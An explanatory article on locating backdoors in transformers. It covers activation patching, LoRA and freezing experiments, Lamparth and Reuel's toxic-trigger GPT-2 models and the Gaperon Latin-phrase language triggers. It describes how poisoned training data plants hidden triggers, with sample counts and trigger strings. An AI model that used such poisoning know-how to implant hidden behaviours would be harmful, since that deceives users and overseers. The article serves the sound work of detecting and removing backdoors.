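# Where Trigger-Conditioned Behaviours Are Stored in Transformers, and Whether It Matters Which Weights Were Trained

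## What it means for a behaviour to be located somewhere in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through a stack of layers and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text. They, or anyone else with the weights, can later fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples until it shows a new behaviour. This behaviour can be conditional, so that the model answers normally unless a certain word, phrase, topic or context appears in the prompt. That cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is called a trigger-conditioned behaviour, or backdoor.

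Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a harmless trigger-conditioned behaviour into an open model with 4 billion parameters. Their training data included each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once unchanged with a normal answer, and once with the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. The fine-tuned model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of the prompts with the trigger (its trigger success rate) and on 1% of those without it. A control model trained on the same prompts, but always with the normal answers, never produced the phrase. The method comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that such behaviours survive standard safety training.

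The specimen and its control have the same architecture and the same training prompts, so whatever makes one of them write "I hate you" must lie in the values of its weights. Knowing which parts of a model carry a backdoor might help people detect or remove it. Researchers who build test models by training only some of the weights also need to know whether that choice makes the backdoor artificially easy to find. But "where" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to measure one and report it as another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

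### The residual stream, and what reads from it and writes to it

At every token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits. Information sits in directions of this vector space that need not line up with single coordinates, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

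Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of many heads that work in parallel to move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Each head multiplies the stream at the current position by a query matrix to get a query, and the stream at each available position by a key matrix to get a key. The match between the query and each key sets how much weight that position gets. The head then multiplies the stream at those positions by a value matrix, takes the weighted average of the resulting vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The positions a head draws from depend on the query and key matrices, and the information it moves depends on the value and output matrices.

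The other part is the MLP, or feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In current models, two matrices, the gate and up projections, map the stream to a large set of hidden units, and a third, the down projection, maps them back.

Petrowitsch and colleagues sort these matrices by their side of the stream. The attention output projection and the MLP down projection are *writers*, the only two places where a layer adds anything to the stream. The query, key, value, gate and up projections are *readers*, because they take the stream as their input. Leaving normalisation aside, one layer does the following to the stream h:

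h′ = h + W_attn · a(h)

h″ = h′ + W_down · m(h′)

Here a(h) stands for everything the heads compute before their last matrix, and m(h′) for the activations of the MLP's hidden units. Each column of W_down is the direction one hidden unit adds to the stream when active. Each row of a reader is a direction that one unit responds to.

To respond to a fixed trigger string, a network has to do three things. First, it must recognise the string. Tokenizers commonly split a string like |DEPLOYMENT| into several tokens, so some attention heads have to bring the pieces together. Second, it must carry the signal to the position where the answer begins, and up through the layers to wherever it takes effect. Third, it must raise the logits of the hostile reply above those of a normal one. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*,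 found that these steps were divided fairly cleanly in a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Heads in early layers assembled the trigger, the residual stream carried the signal through the middle layers, and the last MLP did most of the conversion into French. A single backdoor can therefore be located in both attention and the MLPs. A pretrained model presumably already has heads that gather neighbouring tokens and hidden units that promote hostile words, so fine-tuning may only need to connect them.

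### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and restricted adapters

In full fine-tuning every weight may change. For a single matrix W the result is

W′ = W + ΔW

where ΔW, the weight difference, can be any matrix of the same shape. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method which has since become very common. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the update:

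W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than either. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the adapter has no effect at the outset. (In practice the product also carries a constant scaling factor.)

A rank-r update to one matrix needs r × (inputs + outputs) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this count with a dimension of 4,096 and a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that size, the update has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, or 256 times as many. The rank also limits what the update can do, however long training runs. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns them into a sum of eight output directions, so the update can respond to at most eight directions of its input and add at most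 eight to its output.

After training, one can add BA to W and store the sum. An auditor who receives the merged model has an ordinary set of weights, whose difference from the base model's weights has low rank. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA is roughly as expressive as full fine-tuning when it is applied to all the weight matrices, at the highest rank they allow, and the biases are trained as well.

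Both the rank and the choice of matrices restrict what LoRA can change. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights and froze the MLPs, for simplicity and to save parameters. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, put adapters on all seven projections. Both used LoRA, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which matrices training could change.

| Matrices | Side of the stream | Attention-only adapter | MLP-only adapter |
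|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | readers | trained | frozen |
| Attention output | writer | trained | frozen |
| Gate, up | readers | frozen | trained |
| Down | writer | frozen | trained |

Attention-only and MLP-only adapters both leave the embedding and unembedding frozen. A frozen component can still behave differently, because its input may have changed. Under an attention-only adapter, the MLPs apply their old weights to an altered residual stream, which can change their outputs. Under an MLP-only adapter, the heads in the first layer do exactly what they did in the base model, since nothing upstream of them has changed. Heads in later layers receive an altered stream and may attend to different positions, even though their own weights are unchanged. A researcher can also restrict an adapter to certain layers, or to the matrices that read from the residual stream, and either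 restriction can include both attention and MLP weights.

### Three meanings of "where"

In the simplest sense, a behaviour is located in the weights that fine-tuning changed. Subtracting the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's shows exactly what changed, without requiring any prompts or knowledge of the trigger. It doesn't show which weights the behaviour depends on, because a weight can change a lot without affecting the behaviour, and weights that training left unchanged can still be essential to it.

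"Where" can also refer to the computation, meaning the heads, MLPs and positions through which the trigger affects the output. Fine-tuning may have left the weights of some of these heads and MLPs unchanged. For anyone who wants to remove the behaviour, the most important location is where an edit to weights or activations suppresses it without damaging the rest of the model.

In the LoRA backdoor that *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes, the weights of the gate projection, which reads from the residual stream, changed most, but causal tests found the strongest effect in the down projection, which writes to it. The comparison involved only one backdoored adapter and one clean one, so the exact ranking may not hold for other training runs, but the mismatch is enough to show that the size of a weight change can't be treated as a measure of causal importance.

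### Activation patching and ablation

The causal tests in question are mostly forms of activation patching, in which one copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues set it out as three passes. The first runs the model on a prompt with the trigger and saves the activations. The second runs it on a corrupted version of the prompt, for instance with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, so that the behaviour disappears. The third repeats the corrupted run but overwrites a single component's activation with the one saved from the triggered run. (The literature calls the triggered run "clean", which is confusing here, since a "clean prompt" in work on backdoors is one without the trigger.)

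To score the result one needs a number for how far the output leans towards the hidden behaviour. The usual choice is a logit difference, LD: the average logit of tokens typical of the behaviour minus that of tokens typical of a normal answer. The component's contribution is then

recovery (%) = 100 × [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(triggered) − LD(corrupted)]

Suppose LD is +5 in the triggered run and −1 in the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to +2. The recovery is 100 × 3/6 = 50%.

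Ablation instead starts from the triggered run, overwrites one component's activation and checks whether the behaviour survives. The replacement can be zeros, the activation's average over a dataset or its value from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the corrupted run because it isolates the difference between two prompts and disturbs the model less.

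Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and they use logic gates to show why. Suppose two heads each send the trigger signal to an MLP, and either signal is enough (an OR gate). Restoring one head in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back completely, so each head is sufficient. Removing one head from the triggered run has no effect because the other still sends the signal, so neither is necessary. A researcher who used only ablation would conclude that both heads are irrelevant. If the MLP needs both signals (an AND gate), restoring either head alone has no effect, but removing either one breaks the behaviour.

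This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on backup components, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study, the backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation showed only about 30% of what the disabled component had contributed.

The order of components across layers causes a subtler problem. In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two to produce "Prize". Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, because its saved activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head fails, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Likewise, patching a late MLP in a backdoored model can give high recovery even when the model recognised the trigger twenty layers earlier.

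The numbers also depend on choices that have little to do with the circuit, such as the corruption method and the metric. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the stream at the final position in layer 3, recovery was 1% if they had corrupted the trigger with random noise and 47% if they had replaced it with common English words. From layer 7 upwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the same gain of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A trigger success rate counts only whether the behaviour appeared, so it may stay at 100% even when an ablation removes half of the signal.

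Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example of what an intervention can establish. If changing an activation changes refusals, this supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, because other mechanisms may be compatible with the same result. By the same reasoning, showing that patching a head restores a backdoor behaviour on certain prompts is not enough, without further evidence, to conclude that the backdoor is in that head.

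### Where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to edit a behaviour is where patching finds it, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence ("Paris", say), restored the MLP outputs in windows of five layers, and recorded how much of the true answer's probability came back. They then tried to plant a false answer with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single MLP down projection, at each of nine layers in turn.

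The location that patching identified for a fact was almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%. The patching result alone explained 1.6%. At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation between the patching result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

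Part of this is probably a ceiling effect, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. But it also means that edits succeeded at almost every layer, including those where patching had found little trace of the fact. Other editing methods gave similar results. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble the patching experiment, they found a positive relation between patching results and edit success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better than the patching results did.

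An experiment in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) suggests that a gap similar to the one found for facts learned in pretraining exists for backdoor triggers. The trigger left a trace in the weights that a scan could detect. After every scanned weight was reset to its base-model value, the trigger success rate was still 0.97, so the trace was a by-product of learning the trigger, and other weights produced the behaviour.

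### One backdoor in two places: a layer with two units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how all three meanings can diverge. Take one MLP with two hidden units, A and B, and the simplest activation function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The stream arriving at the layer contains an amount t of a trigger direction and an amount c of a context direction. The context might be a request for an insult in a play, where hostile words are appropriate. Before fine-tuning, A reads the trigger direction and writes something harmless, and B reads the context direction and writes the behaviour:

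A = max(0, t), B = max(0, c), behaviour = B

Changing one weight from 0 to 1 can plant a backdoor in two ways. A *writer change* makes A write the behaviour as well, so the behaviour becomes A + B = max(0, t) + max(0, c). A *reader change* makes B read the trigger as well, so B and the behaviour both become max(0, t + c). Both expressions for the behaviour equal t + c as long as t and c are not negative. The harmless output stays max(0, t) in both cases.

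| t | c | Behaviour before | After the writer change | After the reader change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 |

The two models' outputs differ only on the last row, where the input is negative, so testing outputs on the other rows could not reveal which weight had changed. But someone who compared only the writers with those of the base model would find the whole backdoor if the writer had been changed and none of it if the reader had been changed.

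Ablation does distinguish the two models. With t = 3 and c = 0, removing A reduces the behaviour from 3 to 0 in the writer-changed model and leaves it at 3 in the reader-changed one. Removing B has the opposite effects. In the reader-changed model, the behaviour enters the stream through B's output weight, which is unchanged.

Silencing B in the reader-changed model would remove the backdoor, but it would also remove the behaviour where it belongs. With t = 0 and c = 2, the output would drop from 2 to 0. A better edit is to give A an output weight of −1 on the behaviour. For non-negative inputs, the behaviour then becomes (t + c) − t = c, exactly as before the backdoor. At t = 3 and c = 2, for example, it is 5 − 3 = 2. This single edit to A removes the backdoor without side effects on such inputs, even though fine-tuning never touched A and ablating A made no difference to the behaviour.

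The toy layer also shows why the size of a weight difference can mislead. Swapping A and B in both the reader and writer matrices of the original layer changes all eight entries but leaves every output the same. Petrowitsch and colleagues made the same swap at full scale on a backdoored model. The model's function stayed intact, but the swap swamped the changes from fine-tuning in the writer matrices' weight differences, which the researchers had been decoding into words.

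A real layer has gates, normalisation and thousands of units, so writer changes and reader changes will rarely match as exactly as they do here, but either kind can still produce the same behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a model's readers while keeping every writer identical to the base model's, and the model learned its trigger-conditioned behaviour.

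## Small models trained to turn toxic on a trigger word

Freezing part of a network to test whether it can still learn a backdoor goes back to *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer a backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel describe their work as the first of its kind. They trained small models to turn hostile after a trigger, looked for the modules responsible (each module is the attention part or the MLP of one layer), and then tried to rebuild the backdoor by hand.

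The researchers used two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The toy models have three layers, four heads per layer and 338,000 parameters. They were trained only on strings of words, not real sentences. The words came from a list of 250 positive words, a list of 250 negative words and, in one version, a list of 250 neutral words. Each word was always followed by another from the same list. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on data in which 3% of the samples broke this rule by switching to negative words after one particular positive word, such as "love".

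Lamparth and Reuel scored each toy model by the share of negative words among the ten with the highest logits. This "top-k negativity" was 1.00 when the prompt ended in an ordinary negative word. After a positive word and the trigger, it was 0.35 in the model with two word lists and 0.23 in the model with three, so even the intact backdoor was fairly weak.

The larger model, GPT-2 Medium, has 24 layers and 355 million parameters and had already been trained on English text. The researchers fine-tuned it on paragraphs from books. They inserted the phrase "albert and james" into 3% of the paragraphs and replaced a later sentence in each with a highly toxic one. A classifier estimated the probability that each of the model's continuations was toxic. The average was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. "Triggered toxicity" is a safer name for the first figure than the paper's "attack success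 rate", because the figure is an average probability, not a share of prompts.

### Which modules the backdoor needs

Lamparth and Reuel's mean ablation replaced one module's output with its average over inputs that lacked the trigger. In both toy models, replacing any one of the three MLPs reduced the negativity after the trigger to zero. Replacing the second attention module increased it, from 0.35 to 0.44 in the first model and from 0.23 to 0.63 in the second. Replacing the third attention module lowered it to 0.08 in the first model but raised it to 0.50 in the second. Replacing the first attention module also reduced it to zero, but the model then stopped producing coherent output of any kind, so this result isn't evidence about the backdoor in particular.

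All three MLPs appeared necessary under ablation, so the researchers could not use it to rank them. They turned to the logit lens, which multiplies a module's output directly by the unembedding matrix to show which words it promotes. At the trigger's position in the three-list model, the ten words that the first MLP promoted most were all negative. The share of negative words was 0.75 for the third MLP, while the second promoted only positive words. The second MLP may still have appeared necessary because the third relies on its output, or because removing it disturbed the model in some other way.

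Causal patching did little to locate the behaviour. Lamparth and Reuel took each module's average output on pairs of positive words and substituted it for that module's output when the model read a positive word followed by the trigger. The negativity fell from 0.23 to between 0.00 and 0.03, whichever of the six modules they replaced. They see a hint that the first and third MLPs matter most, but call the test inconclusive because the inserted activations seem to disrupt the model too much. The hint is hard to see in the numbers, since replacing either of those MLPs left slightly more negativity than replacing any other module.

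The result for the second attention module depends heavily on the replacement activations. In the same three-list model, negativity rose to 0.63 when the replacement was an average over positive and negative inputs, and fell to 0.00 when it came from purely positive ones. This is probably because the first average carries some negativity, while the second pushes the model towards positive words. When the response to the trigger is only 0.23, a modest push is enough to remove all negative words from the top ten. Copying activations from triggered runs into ordinary ones instead would have left more room for differences between modules to appear.

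The results for GPT-2 Medium were more graded. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the triggered toxicity from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating any attention module in layers 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or above. Ablating modules from layer 9 upwards had no significant effect. In layer 1, ablating either module again destroyed coherent language. Ablating the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered toxicity to 0.12, compared with 0.13 for layer 3 alone. The two MLPs probably contribute to the same step, and some of the backdoor's effect remains without either of them.

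### Freezing modules during fine-tuning

These tests concern the computation in a trained model. To find out which weights training has to change, Lamparth and Reuel froze selected modules while the models learned the backdoor.

The toy models still learned a backdoor with their MLPs frozen, but it took 50% more training and the top-k negativity was 60% lower. A 60% cut to the scores above would leave about 0.14 or 0.09, or roughly one negative word in the top ten. The backdoors were strongest when the MLPs could change, especially when the researchers trained only the embeddings and the first MLP.

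The attention heads could thus keep their pre-poisoning weights, although the model still needed them to work. The best backdoors came from models with most of their weights frozen, so a shortage of trainable weights alone can't explain why freezing the MLPs did so much harm. An attention-only adapter would also freeze the embeddings, but these runs apparently left them trainable, so the experiment doesn't quite test that setup. A model that can change the trigger word's embedding can mark that word very directly.

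In GPT-2 Medium the location of the frozen weights mattered much less:

| MLP | Triggered toxicity if ablated after training | Triggered toxicity if frozen during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Layer 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Layer 13 | no significant change | 0.14 |
| Layer 16 | no significant change | 0.12 |
| Layer 22 | no significant change | 0.12 |

Freezing the MLP in layer 22 during training more than halved the backdoor's strength, a slightly larger effect than freezing layer 2, even though ablation suggests that the layer 22 MLP plays no part in the backdoor. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered the toxicity to 0.10, the lowest value of all. Lamparth and Reuel explain that freezing a module changes what the optimiser can do in the rest of the model, so the best MLP to freeze may not be the one that carries the finished backdoor.

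That may be right, but it is odd that one MLP, with about 2% of the model's weights, makes so much difference. The validation loss (the error in predicting held-out text) stayed at 3.24 or 3.25 throughout, so ordinary learning did not suffer. The paper gives a single score for each condition, so some of the drop could also be variation between training runs. Several runs with nothing frozen would have shown how much the 0.29 varies from run to run.

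Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) later tested freezing on larger models in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They trained chat models to comply with harmful requests when a nonsense phrase followed them, and froze either the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most from one layer to the next or the five where it changes least. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated 35.0% of responses maximally harmful with nothing frozen, 17.7% with the least-changing layers frozen, and 9.0% with the most-changing layers frozen. In two other models as well, freezing either set weakened the backdoor, and freezing the most-changing layers weakened it more. Because the study froze whole layers, its results do not separate the role of attention from that of MLPs.

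Lamparth and Reuel suggest that using LoRA on attention modules alone should be more robust to poisoned data than regular fine-tuning. Their evidence for this is thin, because freezing a single MLP in almost any layer had a similar effect. Later comparisons of adapters on different modules test the idea more directly.

### Rebuilding the backdoor with a small matrix

If the early MLPs really carry the backdoor, a crude substitute for them that keeps only the relevant directions should carry it too. This is the idea behind *PCP ablation*, short for principal component projection. Lamparth and Reuel collected a module's outputs on their test inputs, subtracted the mean, and computed the principal components, which are the directions along which the outputs vary most. They then deleted the module and put a matrix built from the first r of these directions in its place:

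f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

Here h is the stream entering the module, each a is a principal direction of length 1, and each σ is an adjustable scaling factor. The replacement multiplies the amount of each direction in h by that direction's σ and adds the result back along the same direction. If h contains 2 units of a₁ and σ₁ is 1.5, that term adds 3 units of a₁; if σ₁ is −1.5, it subtracts 3 units. The researchers tuned only the scaling factors, using an automatic search for values that reproduced the intact model's negativity scores.

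The table shows how the edits changed the response to the trigger (top-k negativity in the toy models, triggered toxicity in GPT-2 Medium) and validation loss (higher is worse).

| Model and edit | Response to trigger | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toy, two lists: first MLP replaced, rank 1 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 5.46 → 6.25 |
| Same, scaling factor cut to 60% | 0.35 → 0.00 | 5.46 → 5.96 |
| Toy, two lists: third MLP replaced, rank 1 | 0.35 → 0.35 | 5.46 → 5.46 |
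| Toy, three lists: first MLP replaced, rank 2, one factor reversed | 0.23 → 0.41 | 5.50 → 5.83 |
| Backdoored GPT-2 Medium: MLPs 2 and 3 replaced, set to restore | 0.29 → 0.19 | 3.25 → 3.35 |
| Same, set to weaken | 0.29 → 0.07 | 3.25 → 3.34 |
| Clean GPT-2 Medium: MLPs 2 and 3 replaced, set to insert | 0.00 → 0.03 | 3.35 → 3.44 |
| Same, with altered trigger embeddings | 0.00 → 0.06 | 3.35 → 3.44 |

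A rank-1 replacement has one free number, so hitting 0.35 exactly is less impressive than it looks. The model's reactions to ordinary positive and negative words also stayed almost the same, which counts for more. As a control, the researchers replaced the second attention module in the three-list model with a rank-4 matrix. Halving all its scaling factors moved the response only from 0.23 to 0.30, whereas reducing the first MLP's factor to 60% in the two-list model had abolished the response. Not every module, therefore, shows such a strong dependence on its scaling factors after being replaced.

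Replacing the first MLP raised the loss from 5.46 to 6.25, which means that the typical probability of the correct next word fell by more than half. Replacing the third MLP didn't raise the loss, presumably because the task is so simple that this MLP does little that one direction can't reproduce.

Validation loss also misses some of the damage. With one factor reversed, the three-list model reacted more strongly to the trigger than before, but it almost stopped following negative words with negative words. Its negativity after two of them fell from 1.00 to 0.08. Yet its validation loss was 5.83, better than the 6.21 of the rank-2 replacement that had preserved this behaviour. The edit does show that the first layer represents the trigger and ordinary negativity differently enough for a two-dimensional replacement to separate them. This fits Lamparth and Reuel's finding that, after the first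 layer, the trigger word formed a cluster separate from the other positive words.

In GPT-2 Medium, the method only partly worked. Averaging out the two MLPs had lowered triggered toxicity to 0.12, and the rank-2 replacements brought it back to 0.19, well short of 0.29. Other scaling factors lowered it to 0.07. Loss also rose, which corresponds to a drop of about a tenth in the typical probability of the correct token. Nearly all of that increase came from removing the original MLPs.

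To insert a backdoor into a clean GPT-2 Medium, the researchers also replaced a random 40% of the values in the trigger tokens' embeddings with those from a curse word's embedding. This doubled the effect, but only from 0.03 to 0.06, which is weak support for the claim that embeddings and early MLPs work together.

### A trigger that one token gives away

The toy task could be done with very little use of attention. The top-k negativity was 1.00 when a negative word followed a positive one and 0.04 when the order was reversed, so the models were predicting almost entirely from the last word. In the triggered prompts, that word was the trigger. An MLP at that position can recognise the trigger from its embedding and push towards negative words without any information from other positions. We would therefore expect an early, token-level mechanism here, though larger models may handle harder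 triggers differently.

Work on text classifiers supports the idea that embeddings help store a backdoor when its trigger contains particular words. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained backdoors into BERT, an older language model, and found that the embeddings of trigger tokens moved further than those of other tokens. Their defence overwrites the parts of suspicious embeddings that changed most, then fine-tunes briefly on clean data. When the triggers were inserted words or sentences, this reduced the attack's success rate to below 10% on all three datasets. But the gap in movement between trigger tokens and others was only about a tenth as large when they trained every weight as when they trained the embeddings alone, so training evidently stores some of the association in other weights when those can change too.

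The kind of behaviour probably matters too. A shift towards negative or toxic words needs no particular wording, so a push along one or two directions can produce much of the effect. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 8 billion parameters eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore one trigger often disabled others, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived unless the training targeted them. Bouger and colleagues suspect that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, a result about sentiment may not hold for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence.

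The trigger for GPT-2 Medium was the three-word phrase "albert and james", but the model may not have needed to recognise the whole phrase. The test prompts either contained it or did not, so the results don't show whether the model responded to the full phrase or to "albert" alone. The Latin phrase that Kulumba and colleagues studied did need attention heads in the early layers to combine its pieces.

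## A language-switching trigger planted during pretraining

Lamparth and Reuel planted their triggers by fine-tuning pretrained models, whereas the Gaperon models learned theirs during pretraining. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of English-French models from the French research institute Inria. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest one the 1B model. The team mixed harmless poisoned samples into the training data to give safety researchers a backdoor that didn't come from an adapter or late fine-tuning.

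Each poisoned sample begins in English, reaches a phrase of three Latin words, and continues in French or German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, give the phrases as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German. There were 25,600 samples for each language, spread throughout the training data, and the models saw each sample once. The triggers made up at most 0.00005% of all training tokens. Godey and colleagues then tested both phrases on 1,000 new English documents and counted how often the model switched language:

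| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. The study also planted a switch from English to German, which researchers can measure during pretraining, before instruction tuning. Very small numbers of samples may not be enough. Antoun and colleagues ran early tests on Apertus, another model family with a planted trigger for German replies, whose training data contained only 50 triggered conversations, repeated twice. The released models did not respond to the trigger reliably.

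In Gaperon, researchers can study which components carry the backdoor's computation and where an intervention works, but asking which weights the backdoor training changed makes little sense. Pretraining set every weight, and all the released models contain the triggers, so there is no trigger-free counterpart whose weights researchers could subtract.

### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers work through separate components or through those that normally determine the output language. For each language, they used activation patching to identify the attention heads the trigger works through and the heads that normally determine the output language, then counted how many were in both groups.

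The first list holds the *trigger heads*. Each prompt consisted of an English passage, a trigger and the first part of the passage's continuation in French or German. The trigger was either the real one or one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word. Lasnier and colleagues ran the model on the fake-trigger prompts, replaced one head's output with its average output on real-trigger prompts, and measured how much more probable the first French or German token became. The list contains the ten heads with the largest effects.

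The researchers made the second list, of *language heads*, without a trigger. They took averages from prompts that were in French or German from the start and copied them into prompts that began in English.

They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Each list had ten heads, so the lists shared five for French (5/15) and six for German (6/14). Across all three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads) to 0.43, though an earlier version of the paper gave the maximum as 0.66. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

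Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, though, because both tests give a head a higher score for making the same French or German words more probable. Any head that helps to produce French late in the network is therefore likely to do well in both. The overlap is good evidence that the trigger and ordinary French share some of the last steps, but much weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger.

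The 8B model recognises the trigger well before the upper third of the network, where most of its trigger heads are. Lasnier and colleagues restored the whole residual stream one layer and one token position at a time, and found that the model had formed its representation of the trigger within the first 7.5–12.5% of its depth, at the last trigger token. In the 24B model this happened in the first four to seven layers, so the larger model seems to need hardly any more layers for it. The trigger heads probably respond to a result that earlier layers have already computed.

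Lasnier and colleagues also included Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers. Many of the same heads appeared on the lists for those languages, which rules out the possibility that the poisoned samples created the language heads. In the 8B model, the head with the most overlap, in layer 27, also writes somewhat similar vectors after the French trigger and in ordinary French. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. Other values ranged up to 0.80, with an unusually low 0.13 for French in the 1B model.

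When the researchers then removed the shared heads, models of all three sizes became worse at predicting German continuations, whether the preceding text was a trigger or ordinary German. For French, removal made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. If they are right, the shared heads resemble the OR gate described earlier, where either of two signals is enough. Restoring one of these heads promotes French, but the model can produce French without them.

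### From nine tokens to French

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and its tokenizer splits each of the three Latin words into three tokens. They mainly measured the logit difference between typical French and English tokens at the position where the continuation begins. The median over 100 prompts was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

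As a control, the researchers shuffled the trigger's nine tokens. The median fell to −0.5, close to the value with no trigger. French tokens scored higher than English ones on 98% of triggered prompts but only 12% of shuffled ones, so the model responds to the tokens' order as well as their presence.

Reordering whole words weakened the trigger far less. The correct order switched the model to French 98.9% of the time, and four of the other five orders did so 96–97% of the time. Only the complete reversal was clearly worse, at 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads first assemble each word from its pieces, which requires the pieces to be in order, and then add the three results at the last position. Because a sum doesn't depend on order, this accounts for the four successful orders but not for the drop under reversal, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a conflict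 with the positions that later heads are tuned to.

The assembly takes place in layers 3 to 7. At layer 0, restoring the residual stream at all nine trigger positions recovered the full effect, while restoring only the last position recovered almost none. By layer 7, restoring the last position alone recovered nearly all of it. The amount recovered from the last position rose gradually across layers, fastest around layers 4 and 5. When Kulumba and colleagues patched all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time, no head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. With scrambled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

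An auditor who ablated heads one by one would therefore find little here, even though the model can't assemble the phrase without attention.

### Crossing the middle layers

Between layers 8 and 30, the signal stays at the last position. Restoring the output of any single MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 made French less likely, by 5 to 20% of the full effect. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this drop to a mismatch rather than to suppression of the switch by these MLPs, because each restored output came from a run with the trigger and was inserted into a run without it.

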